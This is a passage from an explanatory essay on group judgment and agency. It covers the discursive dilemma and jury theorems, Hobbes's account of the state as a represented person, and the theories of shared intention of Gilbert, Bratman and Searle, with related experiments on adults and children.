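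The judges can use these figures to work out what to believe in the disputed case. With three members, the two procedures give different verdicts only if opinions divide as they do among A, B and C. If each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand, a vote of two to one makes it 70 percent likely to be true. The chance that both premises are true is therefore 49 percent, so the court that finds the defendant liable is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. On the same assumptions, the chance that all three of the workers' premises are true is only about 34 percent, so their unanimous opposition to the sacrifice is probably correct. A much larger company with the same two-to-one split on every premise could be nearly certain of all three.

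The comparison changes if members vote strategically to help the group decide correctly. De Clippel and Eliaz find that voting on the premises then uses members' information better in a group of any finite size, though the gain is usually marginal in large groups. This is compatible with Bovens and Rabinowicz's result, which assumes that voters report what they believe. Members who vote with the final decision in mind can reproduce a direct vote on the conclusion by answering yes to both premises if they accept it and no to both if they don't. They can also vote differently on the two premises, which a direct vote doesn't allow.

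### Which mistakes matter, and what members can judge

For the contract agenda, a direct vote never finds the defendant liable unless the premise-based procedure would too. It therefore produces fewer wrongful findings of liability and more wrongful refusals to find it. Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, similarly finds that voting on the premises is better at avoiding false acquittals when a conclusion requires all of its premises to be true. A criminal court that would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent thus has a reason to prefer the direct vote, even though it is less informative. If any one premise is enough for the conclusion, the direct vote instead produces more false convictions and fewer false acquittals.

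All these calculations assume that members judge the premises better than the conclusion, but sometimes they judge the conclusion better. List imagines a space agency's committee that must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Its experts may be able to tell that something is wrong but not what. Suppose that one of ten components is faulty, and that 60 percent of a large committee rightly suspect a fault, but their guesses about which component is faulty are spread evenly over the ten. Only 6 percent then blame any given component. If the committee votes on each component, it clears all ten and declares the shuttle safe, whereas a direct vote on safety would ground it.

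List advises groups to vote on the questions that members are more likely than not to answer correctly. The choice of questions therefore depends partly on evidence about the members, and a group committed to giving public reasons may have to decide some questions directly to get them right. The shuttle committee can still publish its reason for the decision, which is that most of its experts believe there is a fault somewhere.

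### Accuracy with numbers, and its limits

When a group estimates a quantity, the median takes the place of the majority. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published the results of a competition at an agricultural fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75 percent. Dietrich and List prove a version of the jury theorem for such cases. They assume that members' estimates are independent, that all members are equally reliable, and that on every variable each member has less than an even chance of guessing too low and less than an even chance of guessing too high. As the group grows, the median then becomes more accurate, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches 1.

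This would also remove the inconsistency between medians, because the true values of productivity, employment and GDP are consistent, and a large enough panel would almost certainly find all three. But Dietrich and List describe the assumptions as very unrealistic. The two better-than-even chances add up to more than one, so each member must have some chance of estimating the value exactly, which is plausible for figures rounded to the nearest billion but not for arbitrarily precise ones. Members must also be competent on every variable. As with the judges, someone who is fairly good at estimating two quantities may be poor at estimating their product.

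Assuming independence is the biggest problem, since economists read the same statistics and attend the same conferences. A second theorem allows for shared influences that sometimes mislead members, and assumes only that members tend to be competent. The median still improves as the group grows, but its accuracy no longer approaches certainty. If the shared evidence misleads most forecasters one year in ten, a panel of a thousand will be wrong about that often, however carefully it combines their estimates. The theorem also does not guarantee that the panel's medians will be consistent.

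If the group applies the median only to the premises and calculates the rest, it restores consistency and keeps the benefit of size for the premises on which members tend to be competent. It must still choose the premises, and Dietrich and List note that there may be no clear way to do this for a complex system such as the climate.

### Which procedure people prefer

Psychologists have studied the discursive dilemma much less than economists and philosophers have. The first experiment on which procedure people prefer appeared in 2007, in Bonnefon's *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* Bonnefon asked 1,092 people in France about seven company administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position, for which she had to meet two criteria. Four of the seven thought she met the first and four the second, but only two thought she met both. Participants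 read descriptions of a direct vote and of separate votes on the criteria, then rated which procedure they agreed with more, from 1 for the direct vote to 5 for the separate votes.

The experiment varied two things. The position was either coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the criteria were either easy to combine (being young and trilingual) or hard to combine (being young and having strong management experience). Each participant saw one of the four versions. The table gives the share who preferred separate votes, meaning a rating of 4 or 5:

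| | Coveted position | Unwanted position |
|---|---|---|
| Young and trilingual | 50% | 35% |
| Young and experienced | 52% | 42% |

Separate votes would move the employee and a direct vote would not, so people favored separate votes more when moving was good for the employee, and somewhat more when the criteria rarely go together. Simplicity had the strongest influence. Participants generally found the direct vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Perceived simplicity accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in their preferences, against 1.5 percent for the desirability of the position and 0.5 percent for the compatibility of the criteria.

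Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedures if only the wording changed. In one experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", with the same pattern of votes as before. Later they saw the same table with the words changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated". The share who drew the conclusion supported by separate votes on the two qualities was 61 percent with the positive words and 45 percent with the negative ones. A second experiment, with 244 other people, asked whether the employee was competent *or* motivated, so that a direct vote gave the more favorable answer. There, 57 percent sided with the direct vote when the words were positive and 44 percent when they were negative.

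The positive wording always came first, so the order of the questions may have contributed to the change. People's agreement with each procedure also shifted only slightly on average, though enough to move the majority from one conclusion to the other. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, suggests that people choose whichever procedure guards against the mistake that worries them more, such as denying a good employee credit or wrongly branding someone incompetent. This would be a sensible response to the difference in errors that List describes. But while piloting the materials, Bonnefon also found that many people could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly, so some of the preference for direct votes may reflect confusion.

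The participants in these experiments were judging other people's votes and had nothing to lose if a procedure overruled the majority, unlike the workers who lose their pay rise. The closest evidence about people like those workers comes from older research on mock juries. In a 1991 study, Tatsuya Kameda had some groups work through the component questions before their members committed to a verdict. Members who had disagreed with the final decision accepted it more readily in these groups than in groups that began with the members' verdicts. They had also changed their opinions more, so it is unclear whether they had come to accept being overruled or had been persuaded.

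## Hobbes: a people made one by its representative

A group that lets one person decide everything needs no voting procedure, and its judgments will be as consistent as that person's. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes preferred this form of government. He thought that a population without a sovereign, whether one person or an assembly, could not act or even have a will. His main work on the subject, *Leviathan*, appeared in 1651, two years after the execution of King Charles I. His theory implies that nobody can act for the people against their king, as Parliament had claimed to do.

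### Authors and actors

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person by speech and action, not by having a mind. A person is anyone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. Hobbes calls someone who speaks or acts for himself a natural person and someone who represents another an artificial person. He traces the word to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and says that a representative, whether in court or on stage, "bears" the person of whoever he represents.

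Hobbes calls a representative the actor, and the party represented the author, when that party owns the representative's words and actions. Authority is the right to do an act, which an actor gets by commission from the author. Suppose a merchant sends an agent to buy wool up to a certain price. If the agent signs a contract within that limit, the merchant has bought the wool and must pay, as if she had signed it herself. If he exceeds the limit, she owes nothing, and a seller who did not ask about the agent's commission bears the loss. If the agent had no commission, and the seller knowingly relied on his word alone, the agent becomes the author and owes the money himself.

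Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces this idea to the Roman law of ships and shops, which made owners answer for what their captains and managers did. Skinner describes authorization as arguably Hobbes's most original contribution to the theory of the state. Hobbes had already attributed actions to organized groups in *De Cive* (1642), but without explaining what makes such an attribution genuine.

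Hobbes holds that even a bridge can have a representative. An overseer may act for it, for instance by paying for repairs, but the bridge's owner must authorize the overseer because a bridge cannot authorize anyone. Since ownership depends on law, nobody can represent such things before there is a government.

### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes calls an unorganized collection of people a multitude. Suppose a hundred people stranded on an island throw stones at a passing ship. According to Hobbes, in *De Cive*, they have performed a hundred actions, not one, and an islander who stayed in her hut and did not agree to it has done nothing. In *Leviathan*, such people can become one person in four steps:

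1. Each islander covenants with every other to give up the right of governing herself to whomever the majority chooses, on condition that the others do the same.
2. The majority chooses Ruth.
3. Each islander, including those who voted against Ruth, authorizes whatever she does for their peace and safety.
4. When Ruth makes peace with the ship's crew, the islanders are all authors of that one act, and the island has made peace.

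The islanders may disagree about the ship as much as ever. They are one person because Ruth is one, or, as Hobbes puts it, because of "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented". He thinks a multitude can have no other kind of unity. Agreement alone would not last, because people who unite to win a war fall out once they no longer share an enemy. The sovereign, Hobbes's name for the representative of a whole commonwealth, can give them lasting direction because she can punish those who disobey.

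### No people against its sovereign

Ruth makes no covenant with the islanders. She could not have made one with the people as a whole, because they were not yet one person. She could have made a separate covenant with each of the hundred, but Hobbes says these would be void once she ruled, because any act an islander called a breach would be the islander's own act. So Ruth cannot forfeit her power by breaking her word. If she punishes an islander for trying to depose her, the islander is the author of his own punishment.

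Skinner argues that the main targets of this argument were the "monarchomachs", or king killers, a group of writers from the sixteenth-century French religious wars. One of their books, *Vindiciae, Contra Tyrannos*, described a covenant between the king and the people, with the people contracting as a single person. If the people can make a covenant with their king, they can also hold him to it. Hobbes answers that the people do not exist as a single person who could make a covenant with the king.

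In *De Cive*, Hobbes distinguishes a people, which has one will and can perform one action, from a multitude, which has no single will and cannot act as one. In a monarchy the subjects are the multitude, and "the King is the People". Hobbes therefore denies that a city can rebel against its king, since the rebels are a multitude and the city acts only through the king.

Hobbes has good reason to deny that an unorganized population has a will, and the account of group agents as organized groups implies the same. But this doesn't imply that a population can have only one representative, with unlimited power. A constitution could authorize a king to command the army and a parliament to levy taxes, and the parliament could then refuse the king money in the people's name. Hobbes's own rules of commission allow limits of this kind, since authors own only the actions they have authorized.

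He has two reasons for not applying them to sovereigns. One is that whoever could limit the sovereign would hold a greater power and so be the real sovereign. This overlooks the possibility that several bodies might limit one another without any being supreme. The other is that a government with divided powers falls into civil war when its parts disagree. That was a reasonable fear in England in 1642, but many states have since divided power for generations without a civil war.

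### The assembled people of *De Cive*

Hobbes's earlier book, *De Cive*, also describes a people that is a person without a king. He says that those who meet to found a city are a democracy almost as soon as they meet, because by coming they accept whatever the majority decides. They remain a people only while they have a known time and place to meet again. If they go home without setting one, they become a "dissolute multitude", to which nobody can attribute any action. Hobbes compares the time between meetings to a king's sleep, during which he keeps his power but does not use it, and says that a people that can no longer reconvene has died.

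For Hobbes, an assembled people that gives all its power to a monarch stops existing as a person, so the monarch owes it nothing. But if the people appoints a ruler for a fixed term and keeps the right to meet during it, the ruler is only its chief officer. Hobbes cites the Romans, who made Fabius Maximus dictator and then gave equal power to his subordinate Minucius before the term was over.

The assembled people of *De Cive* looks much like a group agent, because its schedule of meetings and rule for deciding make up a simple organizational structure. It exists before the monarch does and can outlast a temporary one. The founders in *Leviathan* also vote, but each of them directly authorizes whomever the majority picks, and Hobbes no longer describes them as a democracy that hands over its power. A critic of *De Cive* could argue that a people once able to act as one person might do so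 again. That argument does not apply to *Leviathan*, because the islanders who chose Ruth were never one person without her.

### Whose person the state is

Hobbes calls the commonwealth, or state, "one person", and says that the sovereign "carries" this person. Scholars disagree about what the sovereign is carrying.

Hobbes says that the state makes the laws, but also that without a sovereign it is only a word and can do nothing. Skinner addresses this puzzle by separating the state from the sovereign. The members of the multitude authorize the sovereign, who represents the state. The state is a "purely artificial person" because it can act only through someone else. When the sovereign makes a law, the law is the state's. Skinner therefore rejects the common reading that the person created by the covenant is simply the sovereign. On his reading, sovereigns hold an office with duties and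 do not own the power they use.

David Runciman replied that the state is a person "by fiction". Under Hobbes's definition, words and actions can belong to the represented party either truly or by fiction. Runciman takes them to belong truly when that party has authorized them, and the state cannot authorize anything. Skinner came to agree, and in *Hobbes and the Concept of the State* (2018) he describes the sovereign as representing the state, which is a person "by Fiction".

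Both versions of this reading put the state in the same class as the bridge, and Hobbes says nobody can represent a bridge before there is a government. If the same is true of the state, nobody could represent it until it existed, so the covenant could not create it. Skinner's 1999 article contains a possible answer. Hobbes also recognizes a right of dominion that does not depend on law, since a mother in the state of nature has dominion over the child she bears. Skinner suggests that Hobbes had this right in mind when he wrote of the "generation" of Leviathan by the union of the multitude. The islanders could then authorize Ruth to represent the island because they had created it. But Hobbes does not say this outright, and the answer rests on a metaphor.

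Olsthoorn (2021), in *Leviathan Inc.*, rejects the fictional reading and argues that Hobbes changed what he meant by "person". In his earlier works, Hobbes contrasted individuals with corporations, which he called civil persons, but from *Leviathan* on he contrasted people who act in their own name with people who represent others. Olsthoorn concludes that real representation creates a commonwealth, with one common representative standing for each member individually. This conclusion fits Hobbes's statement that every man gives the representative authority "from himselfe in particular", but fits less easily with the passages in which the sovereign bears a single person, the person of them all.

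Fleming (2017), in *The two faces of personhood*, finds two senses of "person" in Hobbes. In one sense a person is a representative, such as an estate agent, and in the other a person is someone represented, such as the agent's client. Fleming argues that Hobbes's state is a character that an actor plays, whereas most scholars think of it as a kind of actor, or in modern terms a corporate agent. If Hobbes has any basic corporate agents, they are representative assemblies.

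On Fleming's reading, a state can owe money without having beliefs or goals. If Ruth borrows grain from the ship in the island's name and then dies, her successor must return it, whether or not the island has beliefs. Rilla, in *On Sean Fleming*, quotes Fleming's conclusion that Hobbesian personhood is "metaphysically thin" and that the word "person" is ultimately dispensable. If Fleming is right, Hobbes explained how a group can have obligations, which is an important part of what companies and states do, but did not show that a group is an agent.

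### An assembly that speaks by majority

The sovereign may also be an assembly. Hobbes explains that it can still have one voice because each no cancels a yes, and the votes left over stand uncontradicted. If an assembly votes five to four for war, the four noes cancel four of the yeses, and the remaining yes is the assembly's voice.

Hobbes worries that some assemblies will be unable to decide. An assembly with an even number of members is often "mute" because its votes are tied, though a tie sometimes settles the matter. If a court divides equally over whether to condemn a prisoner, for example, it acquits him, because it has not condemned him. An assembly in which every member has a veto is worse, because it is likely to be mute on the gravest questions, especially in war.

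Hobbes's method of cancelling opposing votes removes contradictions only within a single question. In the contract case, it leaves one yes on the contract, one yes on the breach, and one no on liability. Each answer is unopposed on its own question, but together they violate the legal doctrine.

Pettit bases his main objection to Hobbes on this discursive dilemma. He grants that majority rule does not require everyone to vote on everything, since an assembly could settle the general framework and leave the details to smaller bodies, but he thinks the dilemma can arise however the work is divided. Hobbes holds that a sovereign is not bound by its own laws, so a sovereign assembly would be free to correct itself, but it could not determine which answer to change by majority voting on each question.

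Assemblies raise another difficulty for Hobbes. He says that a multitude becomes one only through a representative, but an assembly is itself many people, so it would seem to need a representative of its own before it could represent anybody. Skinner notes that Hobbes never explains how this works, and reports David Copp's suggestion that an assembly must represent itself. If it can do so by following a majority rule, then a rule can unite people without a single person speaking for them, and it is unclear why only sovereign assemblies should have this ability. The democracy of *De Cive* suggests that Hobbes once accepted that a whole people could be united in this way.

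### One spokesperson, one agent?

A single ruler avoids both difficulties. Ruth may contradict herself, but she can notice and change her mind. In Pettit's terms she is the island's authorized voice, so if she says that the island wants peace, it does. She also tells the islanders what to do about it, though she can set up routines and step in only when they fail.

This arrangement meets much of the definition of a group agent, because Ruth can form goals for new situations and the islanders carry them out. But Pettit points out that one could equally describe it as an individual agent with many helpers. Hobbes gives this description some support in *De Cive*. He says that when an assembly passes a decree against the law of nature, only the members who voted for it sin, because the assembly's will is artificial, whereas a monarch who makes such a decree sins himself, because his natural will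 is the same as the city's.

The difference shows when the ruler dies. If the island's plans depend only on Ruth's wishes, her death leaves a hundred people with no shared goals, much as an employer's death might leave a household of servants. Hobbes saw this problem in *De Cive*, where a monarch who rules for life must name a successor or arrange a meeting to choose one, since otherwise the city dissolves when he dies. A rule of succession gives the island an organization that outlives Ruth, and a tradition of honoring earlier rulers' promises would let it keep some of its commitments. With enough such rules, the island would qualify as a group agent by the standard that a group must be able to keep and revise its attitudes through changes of personnel. But its new attitudes would still be taken directly from whoever was ruling at the time.

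### The charge of redundancy

List and Pettit argue that a theory of this kind makes group agents real only in a "redundant" sense. According to Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), their reason is that everything such a theory says about groups could be said about individuals. On such a theory, "the island wants peace" means that Ruth wants peace and that the islanders have authorized her. List and Pettit also reject the opposite tradition, which they associate with Hegel, in which some higher force brings a group to life. Their own group agents are supposed to be neither redundant nor mysterious. Members create them by organizing themselves, and the group's judgments can then differ from those of any member.

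The charge is fair when a group has a single spokesperson, at least while she lives. It is less damaging if Fleming is right that Hobbes's state is a character and not an agent, because Hobbes was then trying to explain who is bound by what a ruler does, not to show that the state is an additional agent. A theory that explains this entirely in terms of individuals may be better for it.

Townsend questions whether Pettit can maintain the contrast. Pettit says that a collection of people becomes an agent by noticing that its majority judgments conflict and then reasoning as a group to remove the conflict. Townsend objects that this seems to require a group agent already. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two programs, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. One would drop *Mad Men*, another would drop *Game of Thrones*, and the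 third would drop neither. Two of the three want the diving, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The station cannot satisfy all three majorities, but the viewers have done nothing irrational, because they are not a single agent that must be consistent. If the three judges in the contract case are not yet a single agent either, it is unclear why their conflicting majorities should trouble them.

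Townsend allows that Pettit has an answer to this. Unlike the viewers, the judges share a purpose. Each intends that they decide cases together, and they can't succeed if the court contradicts itself, so each has her own reason to remove the conflict. But Townsend thinks the next step fails, because if the group itself must respond by starting to reason as one, it has to act before it is an agent. He tentatively suggests that groups become persons partly through their members' efforts and partly because others recognize them as persons.

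Hobbes's theory avoids this problem. He insists that the parties to a contract must exist before the contract does, so he has individuals covenant with one another. Pettit could borrow this solution. Each judge could separately agree to use a straw-vote procedure, and after that the group would need only judges willing to change their votes. This would answer Townsend, but it would also mean that Pettit's groups begin as Hobbes's do, with individuals who each accept an authorized voice. Any difference between the two theories would then have to lie in how the judgments that voice expresses are formed.

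## Joint commitment and shared intention

In Hobbes's covenant, each person accepts a common ruler on condition that the others do too. Margaret Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990) suggests that two people commit to a walk together in much the same way, with nobody in charge. On such theories, people's relations to one another create a collective will without a ruler or a voting rule.

### Gilbert's plural subject

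In Gilbert's example, Sue is walking alone when Jack falls into step beside her. Each would like the other's company, but they are not yet walking together. Gilbert argues that this is still so if their wishes are common knowledge, meaning roughly that the wishes are completely out in the open between them, and even if each announces, "My goal is to go on walking in your company."

Suppose Jack then draws ahead. If the two are out on a walk together, Sue can tell him a little crossly to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to. If they merely have matching wishes, she may want him to slow down, and he may be foolish not to, but she has no standing to demand it. Gilbert holds that a theory of acting together must account for this entitlement.

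What changes matters is an ordinary exchange in which Jack asks whether he may join Sue and she says that she would like some company. Gilbert's account of it has five steps:

1. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed, with the other, to the goal of walking together.
2. Once both have done so, and this is common knowledge, both become committed at the same moment. Neither makes a promise first and waits for the other's.
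3. They now have a joint commitment to pursue the goal "as a body". Their separate actions should add up, as far as possible, to those of a single person with that goal.
4. Each owes it to the other to conform, and can demand conformity and rebuke the other for failing.
5. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they had an understanding that allowed it.

Gilbert calls people who are committed in this way a plural subject and holds that every social group is one. By this standard Jack and Sue are a social group, but they lack the organization to be a group agent, as do the rescuers on the beach.

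Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, explains why people who act together have the standing to rebuke each other. When Jack and Sue walk together, Sue has helped to determine how both ought to behave, so she can rebuke Jack in a way that a bystander cannot. The obligation is not moral. Two burglars owe each other their parts in the burglary, even though neither should carry them out.

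A joint commitment also does not depend on what the parties privately want. In another of Gilbert's examples, Marta and José agree to walk to the bank. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says that reaching the bank is still their collective goal, and that each would be at fault for sabotaging it.

Gilbert treats group belief the same way. Jack says "What terrific weather!" and Sue agrees. Their friend Jill then complains of the heat, and Sue can reply, "We think it's great." Gilbert insists that this need not mean "we both believe it's great", since Sue may have agreed out of politeness while privately disliking the heat. She and Jack have jointly accepted a view, and they must now try to appear to be of one mind about it.

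A group can therefore hold a view that every member privately rejects. The employee-owned company also did something no member favored when it bought the guard, but that resulted from the pattern of votes, whereas here the cause is an open agreement. It is debatable whether such a view is a belief. Some philosophers say that groups accept propositions rather than believe them, because Sue can choose to go along with Jack's remark but cannot choose to find the heat pleasant.

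The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports two further objections. One is that Gilbert's account may be circular, because Jack and Sue already seem to be doing something together when they express readiness to each other. Gilbert could reply that a question and an answer are two individual acts, but these acts must also be common knowledge between Jack and Sue. The other objection is that she treats joint commitment as a basic notion, so it may only rename the walkers' obligations rather than explain them.

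### Bratman's interlocking plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), tries to do without any new kind of commitment. He starts from the way individuals plan. Someone who intends to visit her sister next month must find a means of getting there, avoid plans that would prevent it, and not reopen the question without reason. Bratman argues that if two people who plan in this way have the right intentions about each other, they will act together. Applied to his example of two people who paint a house, his conditions are as follows:

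1. Each intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. This is what Bratman calls interlocking, and it excludes tricking or forcing the other into it. In his example of a joint trip to Boston, neither traveler may plan to bring the other in the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that they respond to each other as they work.
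4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

If one person means to paint the whole house green and the other means to paint it all purple, their plans do not mesh. They could settle on green walls and purple shutters. Their reasons don't have to match. One may want to sell the house while the other hates its present color.

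The philosopher David Velleman raised a difficulty for condition 1. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, but neither painter alone can settle what both will do. Bratman appeals to condition 4 in reply. Because the other painter's intention depends partly on mine, I can be confident that we will paint the house if I keep my intention, and that is enough for me to intend that we paint it.

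*Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of lecture notes, records that Bratman first presented his conditions for shared intention as both necessary and sufficient, but later claimed only that they are sufficient. So he no longer has to deny that people could share an intention in Gilbert's way.

On Bratman's account, a painter who stays in bed on the appointed day is irrational because she frustrates her own intention. She also wrongs her partner if she promised to come or deliberately led him to rely on her, but that wrong comes from an ordinary moral principle. Bratman denies that acting together always creates obligations. He imagines a string quartet whose members all admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended self-interest, and insist that none of them owes the others anything. They still watch one another, adjust their timing and play the piece.

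### Searle's and Tuomela's we-intentions

John Searle locates the difference between acting together and acting separately in each person's mind. When it starts to rain in a park, people run to a central shelter, each acting independently. A dance company performing in the same park might make the same movements. According to Searle, each dancer has a we-intention, an intention of the form "we are running to the shelter", from which her intention to run derives. He thinks a we-intention is a basic kind of intention that no combination of "I" intentions can replace.

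In 1988, Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a member of a group has a we-intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle's counterexample is a class of business school graduates who have all learned that selfish conduct benefits humanity through Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to do his or her part in helping humanity by getting rich. The graduates meet Tuomela and Miller's criteria, but they are not cooperating.

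The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* cites a related objection by Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, that the analysis would count every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing course alone) as a shared activity. Even two prisoners who betray each other to get shorter sentences would then be acting together. Tuomela's later theory is closer to Searle's. It distinguishes thinking as a private person from thinking in the "we-mode", which involves group reasons that all participants share.

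On Searle's account, a person can have a we-intention even if no one else is involved. A man who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car has one even if the other person is only stretching before a run. Searle says little about how several people's we-intentions must relate, whereas Bratman and Gilbert make this central.

| | What people need in order to act together | Where any obligations come from |
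|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | an open, joint commitment to a goal as a body | the joint commitment itself |
| Bratman | interlocking intentions, meshing plans, interdependence and openness | promises, reliance and other moral grounds, if present |
| Searle | a we-intention in each participant | not part of the we-intention |
| Tuomela and Miller | an intention to do one's part, with beliefs about success | not part of the analysis |

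Bratman and Gilbert disagree most sharply about short, casual encounters. In Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), two people meet by accident, walk together briefly and go their separate ways. He thinks neither owes it to the other to keep walking. Gilbert replies with Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and understand that they are walking together "as long as that suits them both". Patty may stop whenever she likes, because the terms of their commitment allow it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes Gilbert's theory hard to test by examples, since she can redescribe almost any case without obligations as a commitment with loose terms.

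### What people think walkers owe each other

Both philosophers appeal to what seems obvious about such cases, but they disagree about what is obvious. In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar asked American adults recruited online about such cases. In one study, 153 people read about Will, whose car has broken down, and a passer-by called Alexander. In one version, Alexander walks past. In another, he helps to push for a few seconds, and in a third, he says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In the second and third versions, he then leaves without a word.

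Participants rated how far the two men were acting together on a scale from 0 to 6. The median was 0 when Alexander walked past, 3 after the brief push and 4.5 after the long one. The median ratings of his obligation to tell Will he was leaving were 0, 4 and 3.5, respectively. Participants did not think he had a greater duty to help in any one version, so a general duty towards stranded drivers cannot explain the difference.

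The evidence for a right to rebuke was weaker. When 152 other people judged whether it was acceptable for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?", the median rating rose from 1 when Alexander walked past to 3 after the brief push. But ratings after the long push did not differ significantly from those when he had not helped. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suspect that rebuking a volunteer seems ungrateful, even from someone with the standing to do it.

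They therefore turned to Bratman's case, in which neither person is doing the other a favor. Some of the 160 participants read about two people who happen to walk side by side down Fifth Avenue from 65th Street to 59th Street, and others about two who notice each other and chat on the way. The median rating of one walker's right to call out the other for turning off was 0 without the chat and 1 out of 6 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but the right was still rated as weak. In a fourth study, with 171 people, chatting had a much stronger effect on the obligation to give notice.

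These results count against Bratman's claim that such walkers owe each other nothing, at least as a report of what most people think. They support Gilbert's view less, because people could expect notice simply because it is rude to leave in the middle of a conversation without saying anything. Michael and Butterfill, in *Intuitions about joint commitment* (2022), likewise treat the findings as evidence against intuitions used to support Bratman, not as direct support for Gilbert.

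In a later paper, *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar tested Gilbert's claim that nobody may leave without the others' agreement. Most participants thought that someone who wanted to leave had to tell the others but did not need their permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together creates obligations, but weaker ones than Gilbert describes.

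In *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action* (2022), Löhr objects that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar have not shown that giving notice is enough to avoid letting the others down. Someone who is helping a friend carry a sofa upstairs and announces halfway that he is stopping has given notice but has still let his friend down. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) responded with further experiments and argued that Löhr had misinterpreted their paper. The dispute matters for Gilbert because a person who needs only to give notice can, in effect, withdraw alone.

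### Young children and broken games

While surveys record what adults say about strangers in a story, developmental psychologists have watched how children behave when a partner leaves. *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), by Maria Gräfenhain, Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello, reports two such studies. Tomasello regards a joint goal and a joint commitment as essential to collaboration.

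In one study, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined the child's game uninvited, then abruptly stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds reacted significantly more often if there had been an agreement, for instance by trying to draw the adult back in or waiting for her to resume. The 24 two-year-olds reacted similarly in both cases.

In the other study, the experimenters tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from the game. Children who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy. This resembles the adults' judgment that people who leave should give notice.

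Three-year-olds therefore seem to treat an agreement to play as making a difference. This fits Gilbert's view, because both sides openly express their readiness when they agree. It also fits the view of Bratman, who expects obligations where one person has assured another. The adult arguably played with the child in both versions, but the children reacted less when there was no agreement, which is some evidence that the assurance matters more to them than the joint activity does.

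Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, had pairs of children work an apparatus that rewarded one child before the other. Children aged three and a half usually kept working until their partner was rewarded too, but did so less readily if the two had not been working together. Children aged two and a half did not show this commitment. The older children may have felt an obligation, but they may also have felt sympathy or gratitude, or thought that the rewards should be equal.

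### When commitments conflict

Suppose that Jack and Sue jointly commit to walking to the lake, and then jointly commit to being home by four. Suppose also that the lake is too far away for them to do both. Nothing in how they formed the second commitment required them to check it against the first. Neither can cancel a commitment alone, so unless they agree to drop one, they will be at fault for breaking one or the other.

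Gilbert's account does give them a reason to resolve this. If they are to act as one person would, they should not pursue goals that exclude each other. This helps answer Townsend's question about why judges should care that their majorities conflict. Judges jointly committed to deciding cases as a body owe it to one another to repair the contradiction. But the commitment does not determine which judgment they should give up. Gilbert says only that it provides a framework for negotiation.

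Bratman's painters are in the same position. Suppose that three people share an intention to paint their house, and that doing all of it in the expensive paint would exceed their budget:

| | Paint the whole house? | Use the expensive paint? | Stay within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Painter 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Painter 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

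The majority's plan cannot be carried out, even though each painter's own plan can. Each painter intends that their plans mesh, so she is irrational if she ignores the problem. But rationality does not determine whether they should buy cheaper paint, leave the back of the house as it is, or spend more.

The painters could take the questions in order, adopt the plan closest to everybody's, or let one person decide. Gilbert allows for such methods in what she calls non-basic cases, in which people jointly commit to accept whatever a certain process produces, such as the decisions of one of them. Joint commitment then explains why the painters must accept the result, but the impossibility theorems still apply. If the process is a majority vote on each question, the painters are jointly committed to a plan that they cannot carry out.

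### Millions of strangers

Bratman limits his theory of shared intention to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that theories modeled on duets and house painting cannot explain what he calls "massively shared agency", such as the writing of Wikipedia. Shussett reports that Shapiro regards authority as one of the main ways large numbers of people can act together.

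Many members of a large organization do not intend its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds to win the space race with the Soviet Union. She wants a career and a mortgage and has no interest in the race. The country can use her work without her sharing its intention, so her intentions and those of others like her do not explain why it has that goal.

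Butterfill (2025) argues that different theories suit different cases, and notes that List and Pettit, as well as Bratman, already say something similar. On this approach, plans like those of the house painters explain small, informal activities, while treating a large organization as a group agent with attitudes of its own explains its conduct.

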